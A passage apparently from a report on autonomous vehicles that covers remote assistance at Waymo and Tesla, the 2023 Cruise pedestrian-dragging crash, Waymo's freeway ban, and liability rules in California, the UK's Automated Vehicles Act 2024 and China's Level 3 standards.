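Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay when its staff work from the Philippines, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is more relevant to Tesla than to Waymo. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second that the connection to the Philippines adds. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, the car travels 67 metres. For remote assistance, the connection delay therefore matters far less than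 how long the agent takes to understand the scene and whether the car checks that the answer still suits the situation on the road.

### How many cars each person handles

About 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, although some would have been parked or charging. Waymo does not assign agents to particular cars, and it withheld its own staff-to-vehicle ratio as confidential business information.

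Waymo also declined to disclose how often its cars ask for help, as did the other six companies. The number of staff gives only a loose upper limit. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. The real rate may be much lower, since Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

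The only comparable public figures come from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that was Waymo's main rival until 2023. That November, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its system drives. This is reasonable, because some requests concern matters unrelated to driving, such as litter on the back seat, and a cautious system may request confirmation it does not need. But Waymo could publish the rate of requests that changed what the car did. Without that rate, a regulator cannot tell whether remote staff occasionally help with unusual situations or regularly make decisions that the software can't.

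Waymo has disclosed more in other areas. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme and confirmed that it met an industry code of practice. Unlike some companies, Waymo does not redact the crash accounts in its reports to NHTSA. It was less forthcoming about where half its remote staff worked. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some worked in the Philippines.

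### When a remote person becomes a fallback user

A Level 3 vehicle can have a remote fallback user, so an empty driver's seat does not prove that a taxi is Level 4. The simplest test is what the car would do if nobody answered its request for help.

Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Aurora all say that a vehicle that loses contact with its remote staff can pull over or reach another safe state. The Level 4 definition requires this ability to stop safely without a response from a person, but Markey's office treats the companies' statements as a concession that the cars rely on people. A service can need staff to complete trips without needing them for safety. Similarly, a Level 4 vehicle's prompt to a passenger can concern only the rest of the journey.

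That test doesn't account for the danger of a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

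The car had stopped correctly and could legally have stayed there. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. The agent worked in Michigan, so distance from the United States and unfamiliarity with American roads are unlikely explanations, although Markey's office cites the incident alongside its concerns about overseas staff.

The incident weakens the industry's assurance that its cars will reject bad advice. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and refuse to drive into a cyclist. The answer to a factual question is much harder for the car to check, because it sent the question when its own software could not settle the matter. A safer design might have required a second opinion, or kept the car stationary until its own software had ruled out an extended stop arm.

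Under the SAE definitions, the agent in Michigan was not a fallback user, because the agent never drove and had no duty to take over, and the car was already safely stopped when it requested help. The service remained Level 4, even though a person made the decision that broke the law. The levels describe who drives and who responds to failures, and have no separate category for a person whose advice can make a safe car unsafe.

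Waymo's 2 mph tool raises a different doubt about the Level 4 label. Suppose a car's own system fails, and the car stops in a motorway lane beside an open shoulder and needs an agent's prompt to get out of the traffic. In Bryant Walker Smith's terms, the car has reached its attainable minimal risk condition but not the expected one. If the company relies on the agent to complete the move, the agent is performing part of the fallback. If the tool is only a backup for a system that can nearly always reach the shoulder, the Level 4 label is reasonable. Data on how often staff use the tool would help show which description is right.

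Tesla's remote driving is also on the boundary between conditional and full automation. A person who remotely steers a taxi at 10 mph is its driver for those few metres, whatever the level of the system that drove it there. Tesla allows remote driving to begin only when the car is stationary, so the remote driver does not have to take over a moving car. The service would effectively be Level 3 if cars regularly stopped in dangerous places and depended on a remote driver to move them.

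### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A Level 4 car can also cause harm by carrying out its own fallback. A January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, gives the fullest account of the best-known case and includes an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:30 on the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both set off while a woman was still crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

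The car then pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent traced the decision to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic. If the software had identified a frontal collision with a person, the car would have stayed where it was. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her as a pedestrian. The car stopped because it detected abnormal wheel movement, although it had not detected that she was trapped.

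The car pulled over without an order from remote staff, starting within seconds of its first stop, before a person could have assessed the scene. The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre and sent a clip of about three seconds, which showed the impact but not the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

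A rule about where a car should stop also needs a condition about when it is safe to move, because a car can injure somebody on the way to a minimal risk condition, the state it should reach. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. The pullover was better than the first stop if judged only by where the car ended up, and it is consistent with Smith's proposal that a car should normally leave the active lanes.

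A remote assistant could provide that condition if the car waited for one. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child near a school after braking to below 17 mph, then stopped in its lane. The child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called emergency services and only later directed the car to move to the side of the road.

Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, "with or without" confirmation from staff. This protects people if the connection fails or nobody is free to answer, but the car must then work out for itself whether anyone is underneath or in front of it. If it cannot tell, staying still is probably safer on a slow city street, but on a motorway a stationary car could be more dangerous than a moving one.

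### How regulators responded to Cruise

Cruise met officials from the California DMV the day after the crash. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the pullover from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff, who knew about the dragging, had not pointed it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to deceive the officials.

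On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and another $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. In a later tally of permit holders, the California State Assembly still listed both of Cruise's permits as lost.

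The company could probably fix the software fault more easily than it could regain the regulators' trust. Regulators of driverless cars depend heavily on the company for evidence, because nobody in the car can describe what happened. The penalties gave other operators a strong reason to disclose problems voluntarily.

### What still separates these services from Level 5

Unlike a Level 5 car, Waymo's cars are confined to mapped service areas, which leave out most of the United States. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 American metropolitan areas in November 2026, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives the company's figure of 13 operating areas.

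Waymo is also allowed to operate in a larger area than it serves. In November 2025, the California DMV extended the company's permitted territory well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. But Waymo gave no timetable for serving most of the new area, and it still needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to start in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

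Weather limits where such a service can expand. In January 2026, Education Week (2026) listed Waymo's existing markets as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Austin and Atlanta, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow. None of these has long, snowy winters. Waymo planned tests in colder cities, including Philadelphia and St. Louis, but driving there with a trained specialist on board is much less demanding than carrying passengers through a snowstorm.

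Road type became the most visible limit on driverless taxis in late 2026. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and offered them in five markets. It paused them in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It later resumed the rides.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its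 cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It issued two recalls, which Claims Journal reported on 23 November in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its cars and also address a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

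The cars remained Level 4 after the ban, because shrinking a Level 4 car's operating domain does not change its level. The level is therefore a poor measure of how useful or capable a service is. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel who has to watch for mistakes, so the same software requires a supervisor on freeways but not on side streets.

Waymo's safety record is nevertheless strong. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Like Tesla's safety figures, this one measures the combined performance of the software and the people who help it. It is good evidence about the taxi service as passengers use it, but not about how the cars would perform on rural roads in winter.

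A Level 5 car can still receive human help, since even a car that could drive everywhere might sometimes benefit from advice. But a car does not qualify as Level 5 if it needs a person to get through situations that ordinary drivers manage alone. For example, during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city and Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Most human drivers treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking for help. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had handled thousands of dark signals, but that a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

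That episode also shows a weakness of a shared pool of staff. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough when problems occur at random, but in a blackout, an earthquake or a flood, hundreds of cars can need help in the same minute, when clear roads matter most.

### California's permits

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which it phased in later. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. For cars, each stage of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles. The company must also describe its *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe.

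The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only six that had received permits to test them without one.

In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV sets standards for remote staff, including licences for those who drive and training for those who assist. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. If local officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Each company therefore needs enough staff to meet these time limits during a citywide emergency.

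The DMV stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver switched the system off, because it found that those reports gave little insight into safety. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a failure that affects the driving. This should produce fewer trivial reports, but it gives companies more discretion over what counts as a failure. Companies must also report when a driverless car becomes immobilised.

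The rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather without withdrawing its whole permit. This was an advantage in 2026, when the DMV banned Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets. In 2023, by contrast, it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits.

### Federal rules and the brake pedal proposal

No federal standard covers remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that each company sets its own limits on delay, staffing and qualifications. Markey published the findings on 31 March 2026 with a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

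Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the June 2026 proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement as part of the Trump administration's effort to ease regulation and speed up the development of self-driving vehicles. The change would help companies such as Zoox, whose taxi has no steering wheel or pedals, but would make little difference to Waymo's Jaguars, which have ordinary controls.

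Removing the pedals makes the fallback more important. If a Jaguar stops across a tram line, a police officer or a Waymo employee can get in and drive it away. A car without manual controls has to be moved another way, such as by a tow truck or a remote driver. California's definition of an immobilised vehicle already allows for a remote driver moving such a car. A federal rule that allows cars without pedals but doesn't address remote driving would leave the safety of remote driving to the states and the companies.

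Until the rules change, a company can ask NHTSA for an exemption. The usual kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Zoox operates under a different exemption, for demonstrations, which expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements. NHTSA can therefore attach conditions to remote assistance, but only for companies that need an exemption, and Waymo does not need one because its cars have pedals.

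Congress has not settled the matter. The House passed a self-driving car bill called the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. In early 2026 a House subcommittee took up a new bill with the same name, which would require safety cases and allow far more exemptions. Waymo told Senator Markey in February that it wanted Congress to pass a national framework. A single law would spare companies from following different rules in each state. It could also weaken oversight if it overrode state powers like California's before NHTSA had equivalent ones.

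### Who answers for a traffic offence

Traffic law traditionally punishes the driver. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but let it go because there was nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation.

The notice is useful mainly because it alerts the DMV to the offence and lets it look for a pattern. One human driver's illegal turn is little evidence of how others drive, but when a Waymo makes the same mistake, the fault may be in the software of more than 4,000 cars. A company has no driving licence on which to collect points, and a modest fine would have little effect on Alphabet, so the penalty that matters is a restriction on the permit.

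Other states hold the company responsible more directly. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Education Week reported that local police cited Waymo after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta.

Under the Texas rule, the agent who answered "No" in the school bus incident was not the operator, so Waymo is responsible for the traffic offence. This is fairer than treating the agent as the driver, because the agent saw the scene through the car's cameras and had no control over how the software used the answer. Without such a rule, a remote assistant could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones, like the backup driver in Tempe. Waymo may still discipline its staff, and says it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake.

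Someone who remotely steers a Tesla taxi into a parked car at 10 mph is driving in the ordinary sense and could be personally at fault. Tesla, as the employer, would probably have to pay for the damage. If investigators could obtain Tesla's records of the remote session, they could determine whether the person or the system was in control.

Responsibility is relatively clear for these taxis because one company usually develops the system, runs the fleet and directs the remote staff. It would be less clear if private owners could buy Level 4 cars. California has prepared for this by defining an "end user" as someone who owns or leases a driverless car but did not make its driving system. This lets its rules separate the owner's duties from the manufacturer's. An owner who never drives could still be responsible for worn tyres or a dirty sensor, while the manufacturer could be responsible if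 the car ran a red light.

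## The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The United Kingdom has passed a separate law for vehicles that drive themselves, while California and Texas have adapted traffic laws written for human drivers. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) bases its test on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, rather than on the SAE levels. It also sets out who is responsible for the driving. The Act applies in Great Britain, and its main provisions are not yet in force.

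### Why the levels made a poor legal test

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), explains why they did not tie their proposals to the levels. A level depends on the designer's intent, so tests cannot conclusively verify it, but a regulator deciding whether to let a driver look away needs something it can check. The Law Commissions also found that even people who worked in the field understood the levels differently.

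The line between Levels 3 and 4 was a particular problem because a vehicle stopping in its lane can fit either level. The Law Commissions decided not to distinguish between the two levels, whereas Bryant Walker Smith wants to repair the definitions.

They based the boundary on human attention instead. Driver assistance gradually becomes automated driving as the technology improves, but "humans either pay attention or they do not". Once people are legally allowed to look away, it is unfair to blame them for missing something.

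The resulting test falls between SAE Levels 3 and 4. It is stricter than Level 3 because the car must not depend on a person to notice a burst tyre, but looser than Level 4 because the car's safety may depend partly on a person answering a takeover request.

### The self-driving test and authorisation

A vehicle passes the *self-driving test* if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely (to an acceptably safe standard) and legally (with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law). It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

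The maker's intention therefore still matters, but the government must also be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its maker intends. It judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might qualify for motorways but not for city centres.

A vehicle must have type approval before the transport secretary may *authorise* it. Authorisation is a separate step that changes who is legally responsible for the driving. Approval under UN Regulation 157 alone would not allow a British driver to look away from the road. The authorisation must identify each self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, and where it may operate. If a car has several of these features, it must be possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

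Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company or person responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. This may be the carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture. The entity must be reputable, competent and financially sound. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, it needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties.

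A vehicle commits a *traffic infraction* if it does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, such as running a red light. The entity may have to pay a fine, and the government can suspend the authorisation. When deciding whether there was an infraction, the regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical driver's state of mind. The regulator therefore does not have to ask what the software knew or intended, but the rule excludes offences that depend on knowledge or intention.

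The authorised entity and Widen and Koopman's Computer Driver both make a company legally responsible, but the authorised entity is accountable mainly to regulators rather than to injured people.

A company can avoid these duties by not seeking authorisation. It could sell a system as capable as Tesla's FSD for supervised use, and the driver would remain responsible however rarely they had to intervene. The Law Commissions recommended new offences for companies that describe unauthorised systems as self-driving or mislead drivers into thinking they need not watch the road. Such offences would make it clearer that drivers must watch the road, but would not make it easier for them to do so.

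### The user-in-charge and the licensed operator

Some self-driving features need a qualified person in the car, called the *user-in-charge*, who is in a position to control the vehicle while the feature is on but is not controlling it. The closest SAE term is fallback user. The Department for Transport says this person must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence and be within the alcohol and drug limits. They may use the car's built-in screen for other activities, because the screen switches off when a takeover request comes, but they may not use a mobile phone.

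The user keeps the duties that are not part of the driving task, such as making sure children wear seat belts. Setting off in an obviously dangerous vehicle becomes an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if it causes a death. The Law Commissions cite an earlier case in which an unsecured load fell from a trailer and killed a pedestrian, a kind of accident that good automated driving would not prevent.

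When a feature needs no user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger. A licensed operator must oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. One company may be both the operator and the authorised entity, as Waymo probably would be. It is a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it unless an authorised feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey.

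The Department for Transport expects some operators to use remote assistance. It says this assistance should not be critical to safety, and the automated driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The school bus incident in Austin, in which a Waymo car acted on an agent's wrong answer, shows that this may be difficult to ensure.

### Immunity from driving offences

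While a self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge cannot commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding, careless driving or dangerous driving. This immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chooses to leave the car there. It also does not apply if the user has deliberately tampered with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions, or knows that someone else has. The Law Commissions gave the example of a user blowing a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that a system would work in freezing weather.

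French law grants a similar immunity, but only if the driver switched the system on in line with its terms of use. The Law Commissions rejected this condition because manufacturers could write ever longer lists of terms and blame users for breaking them. A user might have to judge, for example, whether rain was moderate or heavy. The Commissions thought the system should not switch on when conditions are unsuitable.

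The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The demand starts a transition period, in which the user has time to take control and the car must keep driving safely and legally. A further signal alerts the user when the period ends. Anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand. The Law Commissions wanted it to include a vibration, because about one person in six has a hearing impairment.

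The table shows who is responsible at each stage.

| Stage | User-in-charge | Authorised self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is on and there is no takeover request | Immune | May face sanctions |
| The transition period is running | Immune | May face sanctions |
| The user has taken control | Responsible as a driver, with some protection from the results of the car's earlier driving | May face sanctions for the car's earlier driving |
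| The transition period has ended and the user has not responded | Responsible as a driver | Must ensure that the car deals safely with the lack of response |
| The car then breaches that safety requirement | Immune from offences that result from the breach | May face sanctions |

The protection after a takeover applies, for example, when the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street. A user who takes control but cannot avoid a collision commits no offence if they drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Law Commissions first proposed a narrower defence, which covered only offences that such a driver could not have avoided. They widened it after consultees pointed out that someone who has just looked up may drive less well than someone who was already watching.

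The rule still leaves a small incentive to wait, because someone who takes the wheel three seconds into a 10-second period gives up the remaining seven seconds of immunity and risks prosecution if they drive badly.

A user who fails to respond to a request to take over may commit an offence because of how the car stops. The Law Commissions expected a car, at a minimum, to stop in its lane under control with its hazard lights flashing. Stopping unnecessarily in a live motorway lane is an offence, so the user could be guilty even though the car did what its authorisation allowed. If the car parks safely and legally, the user has committed no offence. Two users who ignore a request could therefore face different criminal consequences because one car has a better fallback.

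A sudden illness would usually give the user a defence, but the law in England and Wales can be arbitrary. The Law Commissions describe two diabetic defendants who lost control of their actions. One had taken insulin without eating and could plead automatism, which can lead to an ordinary acquittal, while the other had not taken insulin and had to plead insanity. The Commissions left this problem to a wider reform of criminal law.

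To claim immunity, the user must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, unless they are relying on the car's unsafe response, that no properly issued takeover request had expired. This could be difficult without the car's data. A user who argues that the car responded unsafely after the deadline needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

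### The insurer pays first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate the victims of a crash the vehicle causes while driving itself, without waiting for anyone to prove fault. These victims can include the person in the driving seat, whom compulsory insurance for conventional cars does not cover. A British user-in-charge would therefore be better protected than an injured Drive Pilot user in Germany.

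The insurer may owe less if the injured person's carelessness, such as not installing a software update, contributed to the crash. It also need not compensate someone for an accident caused entirely by their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate. A user could therefore be immune from prosecution for switching the system on in bad weather but still lose compensation.

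After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as another driver or the manufacturer, so the victim can be paid before any dispute about a defect is settled. A claim against the manufacturer may depend on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commissions found problems with how product liability law treats software, but did not think reform was essential before automated vehicles arrived.

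Whether the system was on still matters. If it was off, the person in the driving seat was the driver and generally could not claim for their own injuries under a conventional policy. Someone who took control a second before impact could therefore be in a much weaker position than someone who did not. The Department for Transport is considering how to give insurers the data they need to settle such claims.

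### What counts as monitoring

The Act makes a car's SAE level irrelevant, but a regulator still has to decide whether a person needs to monitor the car. The Law Commissions distinguish between monitoring the road, the vehicle's condition and the way the system drives. A self-driving feature must not rely on a person for any of these, though a person may have to be receptive to a takeover request.

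The Law Commissions originally suggested that a vehicle could count as self-driving while a remote worker watched it on a screen. Consultees objected that the same monitoring from inside the vehicle would disqualify it. The Commissions changed their minds, and the Act applies the same test wherever the person is.

The Act's definition of autonomous travel would help classify the Tesla taxis in Austin that had an employee in the passenger seat. If the employee was there to stop the car in an emergency, the car was not travelling autonomously under this definition, even though the employee had no steering wheel. A Waymo agent who only answers questions is not monitoring the car in this way. A remote worker who watches several cars and can order one to stop would be harder to classify, because the Act does not define how quick an "immediate" intervention must be.

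If a nervous user chooses to watch the road, ready to grab the wheel, the car is not, strictly speaking, travelling autonomously at that moment. But the user remains immune, because immunity depends on whether the feature is on and who is controlling the car.

### How long a transition must last

The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it, but does not set a length. The Law Commissions thought the evidence was too uncertain to specify one. They regarded the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 as a minimum for motorway lane keeping. Some consultees doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without a much longer warning.

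In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked whether to set a minimum length for the transition period, and whether the arrangements should vary with the situation or the user. Without a minimum, each manufacturer could justify its own length to the regulator. This would be consistent with the results of the takeover experiments, but drivers who changed cars might become criminally responsible after a different number of seconds, although the signal at the end of the period would tell them when this had happened.

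People have long disagreed about whether it is acceptable for the car to stop in a traffic lane when time runs out. Many, but not most, of the Law Commissions' consultees wanted every self-driving car to be able to stop outside the active lanes. The Law Commissions considered this unrealistic, partly because some British motorways use every lane for traffic. The Act requires only that the car deal "safely" with the situation, so the dispute over the minimal risk condition is now a matter for the authorisation process rather than SAE International's definitions. This is an improvement because a regulator, rather than the manufacturer, decides which stops are acceptable.

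### Hazards the car does not announce

A user-in-charge has no duty to respond to a driving hazard unless the car issues a takeover request. Germany, by contrast, expects the driver to notice "obvious circumstances", and France expects drivers to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles.

The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about such duties. They feared that lawmakers would choose hazards the system could not handle, rather than ones an inattentive person could be expected to notice, and that users would take the blame for the system's failures. Even attentive drivers often respond badly to a burst tyre. Incidents involving tyre blowouts killed 612 people in the United States in 2019.

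A self-driving car must detect floods, emergency vehicles and other fairly common hazards itself, even if it can only respond by issuing a takeover request. The Act applies a similar rule to police instructions. If an officer signals a car to stop, the car may immediately issue a takeover request and pass on the instruction by the end of the transition period. If that period lasts 10 seconds, a car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) could cover more than 300 metres before the instruction becomes binding on the user.

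The immunity has no exception for a danger that the user sees. Someone who looks up, notices a child in the road and does nothing commits no driving offence while the system is on. Widen and Koopman would require the person to intervene in such an obvious danger. The argument against their rule is that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road, and so lose the main benefit of the system. The Law Commissions do expect users to respond to something like a small fire inside the car, because that is not part of the driving task.

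### The safety principles and the start date

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. Under the Act, the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall.

The government sought evidence on the principles between June and September 2025 and published a draft on 17 June 2026. The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, interact safely with emergency services and drive themselves only within their design limits.

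The department proposes a standard equivalent to careful and competent human driving. This is higher than the average standard of driving, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious one, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet it. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft as a sensible foundation.

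The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets would be too small to show reliably whether they had met it. Regulators would instead assess how a vehicle behaves, somewhat as an examiner assesses a learner driver.

The draft contains little about the boundary between the person and the system. It does not cover the return of control to a user-in-charge, which the department plans to address in other rules. The ability to drive without human monitoring is central to the Act's definition of autonomous travel, but the draft leaves it implicit.

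The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The separate call for evidence on the detailed rules had run from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, is expected in the second half of 2027. Before then, the government needs to make regulations on takeover requests and on the licensing of operators.

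## China's rules for Level 3 cars

Under a Chinese draft law of August 2026, responsibility for traffic offences would depend on whether the car's automated driving system was on, which the car can record. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for offences committed while the system is active, and the driver for those committed while it is off. This is simpler than the German and British rules because the police need not decide what the person in the seat should have noticed. But it makes responsibility depend heavily on exactly when the system switches off.

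The draft is the newest part of China's rules. A pilot scheme already covers the first Level 3 cars, and a mandatory safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### The 2023 pilot and the first permits

China classifies driving automation under its own national standard, GB/T 40429-2021, whose levels broadly parallel SAE International's, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). At the end of 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three other ministries issued a notice on a pilot of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on public roads. The notice made the entity using the cars in the pilot mainly responsible for crashes during automated driving, according to *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026). It also required liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The entity using a car may not be the company that made it, so the pilot and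 the draft law may hold different parties responsible.

The industry ministry announced the first two Level 3 permits on 15 December 2025. One lets a Changan car drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing. The other lets a car from BAIC's Arcfox brand do so at up to 80 km/h on motorways and urban expressways in Beijing. Both cars may use their systems only on designated roads. Experts cited in China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) called this first step a controlled experiment to gather data and refine the technology.

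Other companies are still testing. In October 2026, Volkswagen announced a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, but the permit does not allow it to sell them (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

According to 武, carmakers had been cautious about mass-producing Level 3 cars because no statute settled who was responsible for offences and crashes. A statute alone may not make them less cautious. Germany had one from 2017, but Mercedes and BMW still withdrew their systems because of high costs and low demand.

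### What the mandatory standard requires

Chinese authorities approved the mandatory national standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, according to 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. TechNode reports that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and also covers remote assistance.

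An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive person doing the same driving, and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. This is close to the British benchmark of a careful and competent driver.

Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that the user of a Level 3 car must remain able to drive and respond promptly to a takeover request. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted. It must also judge the driver's readiness at least once every 30 seconds, using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head.

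These requirements closely resemble the driver monitoring in UN Regulation 157 and have a similar weakness. Because each monitoring cycle lasts 30 seconds, a driver who falls asleep just after a check could go undetected for up to 667 metres at 80 km/h. The choice of indicators also affects how useful Level 3 is to buyers. A car that treats a lowered head as a sign of unreadiness would keep interrupting a driver who is reading a book in their lap.

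Sun did not say in the interview how many seconds of warning a driver must get. The takeover experiments suggest that no single warning time would suit every driver, so what the car does when the driver does not respond is at least as important.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Sun said that a Level 3 car should stop safely at the side of the road, where it does not obstruct traffic, while a Level 4 car should reach a safe area away from traffic, which he described as a higher requirement. On a motorway, a Level 3 car might stop on the hard shoulder, while a Level 4 car might continue to a service area.

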